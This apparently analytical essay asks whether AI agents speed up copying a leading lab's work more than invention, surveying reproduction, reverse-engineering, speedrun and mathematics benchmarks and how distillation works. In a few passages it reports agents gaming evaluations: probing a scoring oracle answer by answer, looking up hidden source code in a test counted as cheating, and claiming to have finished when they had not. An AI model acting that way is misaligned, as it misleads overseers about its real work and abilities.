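Mansfield's 65% and Hassabis's 100 would stay the same if AI cut every cost equally. It probably won't, so these ratios could rise or fall even if AI is no better at copying than at inventing.

Suppose an original costs 100, half of it for research and half for building the product. A copier avoids most of the research, spending 15 on it, but still pays 50 to build, which gives the familiar 65%. (The split is invented for illustration.) Now let AI change one part for both firms:

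- If research becomes ten times cheaper, the original costs 55 and the copy 51.5. Copying now costs about 94% as much as inventing.
- If building becomes ten times cheaper, the original costs 55 and the copy 20, so copying costs about 36% as much.

In the first case, even if AI did all of the copier's research for free, the copy would still cost 50, or 91% as much as the original. Copying mainly saves research costs, so it saves less when research becomes cheap.

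An AI lab's building costs are mainly the final training run, and its research costs are mainly staff time and compute for experiments. Epoch AI says that experiments take most of the compute at AI labs, so a follower that can skip many of them still saves a lot. If AI replaces researchers' time without reducing the number of experiments, the follower would keep most of that saving. If AI also makes the leader's experiments much more efficient, the follower's cost advantage shrinks, even though its own costs fall.

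## Tests of AI agents on reproducing known work

Researchers have tested how well AI can copy by asking agents to reproduce known work. Agents are AI models that can run commands, edit files and work for hours without human intervention. There are good reasons to expect them to do well on these tests.

A follower already knows that a solution exists and often has a hint about where to look, so it has fewer ideas to try. If it can run the original program or read the published results, it can also check each attempt against them automatically.

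The checkable target probably matters most for automation, because agents are quick and cheap but unreliable. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With an automatic test, the follower can pick out an attempt that worked. Without one, it has no easy way to tell which attempts worked, and an attempt picked at random has only a 30% chance of being a success.

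Real attempts aren't independent, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out the core logic of a compiled program without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The comparison model solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If the weaker model's attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% of the tasks within four. Instead, it failed about 70% of the tasks it missed at first on the next three attempts as well. Repeated attempts with a good test make a capable agent very reliable but help much less when the agent lacks the skill the task needs.

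Papers and products also leave things out. Researchers don't always publish all their settings or training data, and they seldom describe failed attempts, so a copier may repeat them. A method that works on a small model may need changes on a much larger one. Someone examining a product can see what it does but has to guess how its developers made it. The tests of copying differ mainly in how much of this information the agent gets.

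### Rerunning code that already works

The easiest kind of copying is to reproduce results using the original researchers' code and data. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests this with 270 tasks drawn from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. At the hardest of three levels, it gets the code, the data and a short description file, but no setup instructions. The agent released with the first version of the benchmark solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level.

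*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that the same agent software solved 35.6% of the hardest tasks when running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% when running GPT-5. By June 2026 the best agents had nearly perfect scores. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of model and software on a corrected set of 39 tasks. The best solved all of them, and the next four each solved 97.4%. Agents did about as well on 19 tasks drawn mainly from physics, engineering and economics.

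Better models account for only part of this improvement. GPT-5 scored 26.7% in 2025 and 84.6% in the 2026 study. Nadgir and colleagues had corrected 15 faulty tasks, some of which had wrong answers or were impossible, and had dealt with 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut. They also ran GPT-5 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The newer GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks inside Codex but only 51.3% inside the benchmark's original agent. Such large gains from software are good news for followers, because improving the software around a model costs far less than training a better model.

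People also copy faster with an agent's help. In a small randomized experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproducing results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers took less than half as long with an agent as without one. The true speed-up was probably larger, since a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person had finished.

However, a follower rarely gets this much from a leader. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench draws its projects from a site that favours reproducible work. In some fields, more than half of published results fail to reproduce even when the original code and data are available.

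### Rebuilding experiments from a paper

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested agents on reproducing 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent gets the paper and clarifications from its authors, but may not look at the authors' code. It has to write its own code, including a script that reruns all the experiments. The researchers then run that script on a fresh machine, which makes it harder for an agent to pass by typing in the paper's numbers.

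An AI judge grades the result against a checklist, which the researchers wrote with one of the paper's authors and didn't show to the agent. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 requirements, weighted by importance. The best agent in the main experiment, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, but reached 24.4% when the researchers stopped it from finishing early and told it to work in small steps.

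Eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning tried to reproduce four of the papers. On three of these, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but improved little after its first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the people because it uses their best attempts and they were allowed to use AI assistants.

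#### One task step by step

One of the 20 papers, *What Will My Model Forget?*, tries to predict which examples a language model will stop getting right after further training on corrected versions of its mistakes. One of its methods uses the model's internal representations of the examples, plus a frequency prior, which reflects how often each example tends to be forgotten.

The agent first writes the code. For example, a checklist item might require code that has the language model BART0 answer test questions from a collection called P3, marks an answer right only if it exactly matches the correct one, and uses the results to build two sets of examples for later experiments. The paper describes this step, so a competent programmer could write the code from the text. The judge reads the code and decides whether it looks correct.

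Next, the agent must run a script that tests the prediction method without the frequency prior on every combination of model, dataset and training method in the paper's main comparison. The script must record an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) for each combination. An agent that tests only one combination doesn't meet this requirement, even if its code could have run the rest.

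Finally, the results have to match, which means the recorded average F1 score must be lower without the frequency prior in every setup. An earlier mistake, such as a slightly wrong set of examples, can prevent this match even if the program runs without errors.

Across the benchmark, agents do much better at writing code than at the later steps. When Starace and colleagues graded only the code, o1 scored 43.4%, against 24.4% on the full task. The scripts that agents submitted ran for five and a half minutes on average, although the researchers allowed twelve hours. That is very little time for experiments that may involve training several models in several ways. Most agents stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve.

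#### Later scores

More recent agents do better but still fall far short of full reproduction. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), a system called AiScientist averaged 33.7% across all 20 papers, about 11 points more than simpler agents given the same model. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored about 29%.

The original code for nearly all of these papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have learned from it, so some of the gain may come from memorization. But OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since the spring of 2026, so the 34% figure is probably out of date.

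Agents had similar trouble reproducing physics papers. *PRBench* (2026) set agents 30 tasks from 11 areas of physics, and the best system scored 34%. No agent reproduced a paper from start to finish. The agents understood the methods moderately well but consistently failed to get the numbers right. A clear description of a method therefore helps a copier less than one might expect, because much of the work is running the experiments and finding out why the results differ. Agents were weakest at that part, at least until early 2026.

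### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reverse engineering by having agents copy working programs. The 200 open-source programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. An agent can run each program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. Hidden tests then check whether the copy produces the same results as the original.

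None of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had fully rebuilt a first program at two settings, once in C and once in Python.

Agents did far better on *MirrorCode*, a similar benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Agents must rebuild 25 programs without the source code. As in ProgramBench, they can run each original program and read about it. They can also see many of the tests and score their code against them at any time. The benchmark hides about a third of the tests so that agents can't pass by memorising the answers.

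| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Can the agent run the original? | Yes | Yes |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds |
| Limit for each attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | A billion tokens (word fragments) or more |
| Claude Opus 4.7's success rate, counting only copies that pass every test | 0% | 56% |

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives scores from MirrorCode's release in June 2026, when GPT-5.5 solved 44% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. Epoch AI estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%.

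The visible tests probably explain part of the difference between 0% and 56%, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways too. Opus 4.7 runs cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, and the model might have done better with a larger budget. GPT-5.4 made an average of only 16 calls per task, which is hardly enough to explore a large program. The benchmarks also use different programs, and Epoch AI took care to choose ones whose behaviour an agent could discover. Critics of ProgramBench found that its tests for one program, seqtk, cover two commands missing from the documentation that agents receive. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and found no such tests.

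In the best MirrorCode result, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, which at 40 hours a week makes the agent roughly 6 to 49 times faster. The range is wide because nobody directly measured how long a person would take to rebuild this program.

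No model solved any of the largest MirrorCode programs, and one attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. But passing every test is a strict standard. Agents that failed usually passed at least 90% of the tests, and one engineer who tried rebuilding several of the programs by hand thought he had never passed them all. For many commercial purposes, a copy that passes 90% of the tests might be good enough to start selling while the developers fix the rest.

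Memorisation may also have helped the agents, since the programs in both benchmarks are open source and their code may have been in the models' training data. Epoch AI checked its programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed none and failed on some that did, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out an effect. When Yang and colleagues made agents write in a different language from the original program's, the two strongest Claude models did worse and all three GPT models did better.

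When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access, their AI judges flagged three of the four models they tested for cheating on 20–36% of tasks, usually because the agent had looked up the source code. The judges often disagreed with each other, so these figures are rough. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), which also uses ProgramBench, tells agents not to look for the source even if they recognise the program, but this can't remove what a model learned in training. A follower copying a leader's secret software wouldn't have that prior knowledge, so the scores may overstate how well agents would do in that case.

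Rebuilding programs also differs from most engineering work, because engineers seldom start with a perfect working example of what they want to build. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post criticising METR's measurements, someone from METR wrote that the MirrorCode tasks were less representative of METR's existing tests than it had hoped. Agents seemed to have solved many of the MirrorCode tasks before the benchmark was finished.

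### Ports and clones outside the laboratory

Three projects from 2026 suggest what agents can do when an engineer sets up the work for them. All three are successes reported by people with an interest in the result, so they provide little evidence of how often such projects fail.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of 16 Claude agents write a compiler for the programming language C, a program that turns C code into instructions a chip can run. By his account, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code in about two weeks, at a cost of nearly $20,000 in model fees. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The agents had no internet access, but they had existing compiler tests and GCC, a mature compiler, to compare against.

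GCC was especially important when the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, because they kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in those files, so different agents could work on different bugs. He wrote that the test has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

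In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described using agents to move 535,496 lines of Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. His agents had even more to work from, since they could read the whole original and check the new version with Bun's existing tests, which were largely in JavaScript and TypeScript. Sumner also knew the program as well as anyone. A port like this is mainly a translation, and a rival without the source code would have a much harder job.

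A rival's product can still be easy to copy if its source code is public. In February 2026 Cloudflare, which runs websites for other companies, announced that one engineer directing an AI model had rebuilt most of Next.js in about a week, for about $1,100 in model fees. Next.js is a popular set of tools for building websites, and its developer, Vercel, competes with Cloudflare. The engineer had extensive documentation and reused tests from Next.js. As with the compiler, these tests specified much of what the copy should do.

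Large companies were copying AI products quickly before agents could do this much of the work. *A Blue Ocean Turns Red in <18 Months*, a blog post, finds that large companies usually clone products such as customer-service bots, coding agents and research assistants within 18 months of the first demonstration. Cloning is fastest, according to the post, when most of a product's ability comes from the underlying model, since everyone can use the same models. If an engineer can now rebuild the software in a week or two, faster coding can't shorten the delay much further. Companies still need time to notice a product, decide that it is worth copying and win customers.

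### Copying a frontier model

A follower that pays for access to a leader's model is in some ways like an agent in MirrorCode. It can run the original and read its documentation, but it can't see how the developers built it. The difference is in what counts as a successful copy. For each command, gotree has one correct output, and an agent that gets it wrong knows which command to fix. The follower's aim is a model that is equally capable, and it can measure this with public benchmarks. If its model scores ten points too low on a test of mathematics, the cause could be the data, the size of the model, the training method or a bug, and the score alone doesn't show which. (Distillation avoids part of this problem.)

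Each check also takes much longer. An agent that can check its code in a minute could do so 840 times in the 14 hours that Opus 4.7 spent on gotree. If each check instead needed a small training run lasting a day, 840 checks would take more than two years in sequence, or a month with 28 running at once. The follower would then need a lot of compute, however cheap its agents were. Small runs also miss problems that appear only in the full-size run.

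The follower also has less information than the agents in PaperBench, which had the full paper and answers from its authors but still met only about a third of the requirements. In November 2026, about five months after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that there was still no open-weight model in the class of Claude Fable. That fits the view that models are harder to copy than programs, though a shortage of chips could explain it equally well.

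Some parts of the job resemble the tests that agents pass. A lab needs software to prepare data, run thousands of chips together and feed experiments to them. Much of this software can be checked against a target, such as an open-source version or a slower program that gives the right answers. A follower can therefore automate a good deal of its engineering, but so can the leader, which needs much of the same software. The follower gains more than the leader only where the leader has shown it something specific to aim at.

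To see how much this might shorten the follower's delay, suppose that matching a leader's model takes six months, with an invented split of three months for engineering, one for waiting on experiments and two for the final training run. If agents make the engineering 6 times faster, the low end of the gotree estimate, the total falls to 3.5 months. At the high end, 49 times faster, it falls to about 3.1 months, less than two weeks sooner. After that, the follower can catch up faster only by running fewer or shorter experiments or finishing the training run sooner.

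## Tests of AI agents on finding new results

Automation helps a follower narrow the gap with a leader only if agents are worse at finding new methods than at rebuilding known ones. The ideal test would give the same agents the same problem twice, once with an answer to copy and once without. Few researchers have done that, but several groups have tested agents on a public contest where they can both copy existing methods and invent new ones.

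### A race to train a small model

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Everyone trains on the same text with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't trained on, falls to 3.28. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speed-up of about 31 times.

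In April 2026 a researcher at METR, with help from Claude, sorted the records by depth and origin. Shallow records came from changes such as upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting, moderate ones needed some expertise, and deep ones relied on a new idea or an unexpected use of an old one. The top category, breakthrough, was for new research that others widely adopted, such as Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training that Moonshot later used for Kimi K2. Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times faster, while the deeper ideas contributed a further factor of only about 1.5.

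The researcher classified a record as imported if it applied a published technique directly, adapted if the technique needed significant changes, and invented if the idea began in the contest. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later ones were inventions. Early contestants were mostly catching up with published research, and as they ran out of published techniques to use, they had to come up with more ideas themselves.

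Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. Known ideas, some of them heavily reworked, therefore made training about 20 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Most of the progress in this contest was a kind of copying, even for the people setting the records. A leading lab probably has fewer outside ideas left to import than newcomers to a contest, so I expect invention to matter more at the frontier.

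Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. *Aster* (2026), a paper on one of those systems, reports that three of the four cut training time by 0.9% to 1.6%. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. But recent human records looked much the same, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed or how much the people steered the AI. Four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people.

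### The same race with and without hints

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) came close to the ideal test, with 19 tasks built from the contest's history. In each task, an agent started from the code for one record and tried to match the next. Some agents got a description of the improvement, written as pseudocode, a short text or a miniature paper, and others got no hint.

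The score was the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered. If the next record cut the time from 200 seconds to 180 and the agent reached 196, it scored 20%. Without hints, agents recovered less than 20% on average. Hints raised the scores, but agents in mid-2025 still struggled to copy improvements that the hints described in detail.

Newer agents can beat the human record, though mostly by using other people's ideas. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, ran two agents for about two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change little except the method for updating the model's parameters. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 training runs and that Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990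 for the best human entry at the time.

The agents' record score was a new result, but they reached it mostly by combining and tuning methods that people had already posted. When the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Claude found one of its most useful components only after a restart, when it looked again at other contestants' submissions.

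In August 2026 the company repeated the exercise with 18 models and no internet access. By then the best human entry needed 2,600 steps, and agents started from code that needed 3,290. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives the share of that difference each model closed:

| Model | Steps | Share of the difference closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
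| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |

These are each model's best runs, and two runs of the same model could easily differ by 50 steps. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models came up with similar ideas, and the better ones did better by running more careful experiments and returning to ideas they had dropped too early. The open-weight Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 5, so a follower doesn't need a leader's model for this kind of work.

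A separate study by METR (2026) compared what agents and people achieve for the same money. Based on interviews with two prolific contestants and an AI model's estimates, METR put the cost of each 1% improvement at very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Agents were better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model, after which they ran out of improvements they could find. A person achieves an improvement of about 1.2% for $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found some.

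### Nine agents with a score to climb

Agents have done much better on a research problem at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers. A score of 0.23 would then mean the strong model is right 64.6% of the time, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

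Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The people were tuning existing methods rather than searching for new ones, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best, or by changing one answer at a time to find out which was correct. The researchers also gave each agent a different direction to explore. When they didn't, the agents converged on a few ideas and made slower progress.

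The best new method also worked on tests of mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a larger model with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their own setup was at fault. Agents can clearly find new methods for a problem that has a score, but it is less clear how often those methods will help with the larger goal that the score represents.

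### Research questions without a score

Most research doesn't come with such a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as if for a leading conference, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

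The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the human researchers' early approaches.

The agents went wrong when they had to interpret the evidence. They tested their ideas on small datasets, often hand-picked or artificial, and abandoned those ideas too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept telling the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems,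 except that it spent the whole budget in about two days.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the same question their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The human researchers had spent months on the work, while the agents got six days. However, the agents didn't use all the time and money they had.

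Still, the agents lacked guidance that a follower can easily get from a finished paper. The paper shows which idea held up, which data made for a fair test and when the evidence was strong enough. A follower can rely on the original researchers' judgement and leave the engineering to agents. Nobody has yet published a test in which the same agents get the finished papers and try to reproduce them.

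### Solved and unsolved mathematics

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison of copying and frontier research because computers can check the results of both. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level problems with known answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of the same model on unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 questions that Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that Bloom thought were both difficult and important. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the four other models solved none.

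The fall from 97.6% to 3% overstates the difference between known and new results. Tier 4 requires only a correct answer, while the Erdős test requires a complete proof written as code. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean. The open problems are also harder on average, because people had already solved many of the easier ones. Tier 4 also isn't really a test of copying, because the model never sees the solution, although one is guaranteed to exist.

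Epoch AI ran further attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved five of the 68 problems in all. Together the attempts cost more than $220,000. Based on the prices Epoch AI lists, the 14 successful attempts cost at most about $5,400 in total, and most of the remaining spending went on problems that Astra never solved. Someone who knew in advance which five problems to try could have avoided most of the cost, even without seeing a proof. A follower gets some of that information when a leader announces a result.

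In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open math problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, cited a report that two publicly available models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, had since proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window. He thought the barrier was often just asking the right question. The models might have found OpenAI's proof online, which weakens the evidence, but the report suggests that a follower with an older model can redo some discoveries once it knows about them.

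Sometimes an apparent discovery turns out to be an existing result. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions in papers that Bloom hadn't come across.

### Results since October 2026

The gap between solved and unsolved mathematics has narrowed quickly. All 68 of Bloom's problems were open in August. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many through OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The count isn't directly comparable with Astra's 2 out of 68, because it includes solutions by anyone with any budget.

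On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checks used several independent programs. Lean can confirm only that a file proves the theorem written in it, so the groups also checked that this theorem was the Riemann Hypothesis.

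According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the approach. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a technique that fails for whole numbers, so he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me".

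The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to argue that AI can only recombine known results, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't show that an agent could have done the same alone. We also don't know what the proof cost or how many other conjectures Anthropic tried. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no human yet fully understood the argument.

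Improving a known proof was quick. The original ran to about 17.4 million lines, and Mowshowitz reported within days that Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Any mathematician or rival lab can now start from the shorter version, but AI labs are much less likely to publish a valuable new training method in a form that anyone can check.

### Whether checking explains the difference

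The line between what agents can and can't do might not run between copying and discovery at all. It might run between work that a program can check and work that needs slow tests or human judgement. Wen and colleagues call the first kind "outcome-gradable", and Kirgis and colleagues draw a similar line. The main results fit into four groups:

| | A program can score each attempt quickly | Checking is slow or needs judgement |
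| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Rerunning published code: the best agent solved every task. Rebuilding software with visible tests: 56% | Rebuilding a paper's experiments: about 34% |
| Finding something new | Weak-to-strong training: 0.97, against 0.23 for people. Open Erdős problems: 2 of 68 in September 2026, with more solved since | Two open research questions: both papers rejected |

The scores aren't on a common scale, so only large differences mean much. Agents did better at both copying and discovery when there was a quick way to check their answers. But in September they still failed on nearly all of the Erdős problems, even though answers to those could be checked perfectly.

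An agent can use a score to check whether an attempt worked, but the score gives it little help in choosing what to try next. That is why hints helped in the speedrun even though every agent could measure its training time, and why Prime Intellect's agents did well with borrowed ideas but made no progress when they needed new ones. A follower can get such hints and ideas from the leader's work.

The value of a good hint depends on how much it costs to check each attempt. If an agent needs 100 attempts to find a method unaided and 5 with a hint, the hint saves $95 when each check costs a dollar and $95 million when each costs a million dollars. METR expects some AI research to be cheap to check, including ways to make finished models run more efficiently. But the true value of a new pretraining method may become clear only after millions of dollars of training at full scale.

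Being able to check their work matters most to whether agents can do a job at all, and knowing the answer reduces the number of checks they need. The advantage of knowing the answer should shrink as agents get better at choosing what to try, as seems to be happening in mathematics. It will probably last longest where each check is expensive.

### What each explanation predicts

Labs do both checkable and uncheckable work. Suppose agents make checkable work ten times faster and don't speed up the rest, and that 60% of each lab's own research is checkable. Each lab's own research then runs about 2.2 times as fast overall. The table applies these assumptions to the earlier example, in which the follower starts six months and six points behind. It leaves out the time a training run takes, and all the percentages are invented.

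| Share of copying that is checkable | Copying speeds up by | Lag in the long run | Gap in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 1.7 months | 3.7 points |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.8 months | 6 points |
| 40% | 1.6 times | 3.8 months | 8.3 points |

We can tell which explanation is right from the capability gap, which narrows in the top row and widens in the bottom one, but not from the lag, which falls in every row.

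If copying is simply easier to automate than discovery, results should look roughly like the top row wherever a leader has shown what is possible. Followers would gain ground in all of these areas, including ones that are hard to score, such as writing. Leaders would have good reason to hide their methods and delay their releases.

If what matters is how quickly results can be checked, the answer depends on the kind of work. Agents would speed up both labs in coding and mathematics, so the follower would trail by less time there but still not catch up. Neither lab would speed up on work that needs human judgement, which includes some copying. A follower that wants its model to write as well as a rival's, or to show similar judgement on long tasks, has an example to imitate but no quick way to score its attempts. If the leader has a private test for such a quality and the follower doesn't,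 only the leader can put agents on the problem. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, the field their agents worked in.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than improving well-defined scores. If, as Anthropic claims, the frontier advances mainly by scaling up and fixing what breaks, then much of the work has a score, though often one that is expensive to measure.

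The balance could also shift if AI systems become good judges of research. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, and the human experts agreed with many of its criticisms. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer might reject good papers too. A reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad would give agents a score to optimize on open-ended questions. The first lab to build one could automate a kind of discovery that its followers still had to do by hand.

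## What distillation transfers

Distillation spares a follower much of the work of finding out how a leader's model was made, because the follower can train its own model directly on the stronger model's outputs. If this works well, it raises the copying rate, δ. The most informative experiments use small models, but the debate over distillation is about large ones.

### How a lab distils a model

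Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Suppose a lab wants its student to get better at competition mathematics. It gives the teacher 100,000 problems, perhaps several times each, and saves the answers and any working the teacher shows. If the lab knows the correct answer to each problem, a program can then discard every solution that ends in a wrong one. Other programs remove duplicates and garbled text.

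Next the lab fine-tunes the student, which means further training a model that can already predict ordinary text. The student receives a problem and the beginning of the teacher's solution, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the teacher's next word was "therefore" and the student gave it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this penalty, which falls to about 0.7 when the probability reaches 0.5. After billions of words, the student's solutions look much more like the teacher's.

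In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a stricter form of distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with a model they reach over the internet. They see only the word the teacher picked. Each word is one draw from the teacher's probabilities, so over many examples the student still moves toward those probabilities, but it needs more text.

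The last step is reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. The student tries each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The teacher's solutions help much less here because the method compares the student's successful attempts with its failed ones. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, and the follower has to supply that compute itself.

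Fine-tuning makes the last step much easier to start. If a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and the student learns almost nothing from a batch without one. If fine-tuning raises the success rate to one in 50, the chance rises to 28%.

### Cleaning data and grading answers

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Chinese distillation, lists four ways a follower can use a stronger model. The follower can have it write new training examples, collect its reasoning, have it clean an existing dataset, or have it grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Labs also use stronger models for these last two jobs, which give the student nothing to imitate. Checking simple arithmetic doesn't require a strong model, but judging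 whether a student has correctly translated a whole codebase into another programming language takes a very capable one.

*Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, adds that a follower can ask the stronger model to criticise and improve a piece of reasoning, then train its own model on the corrections.

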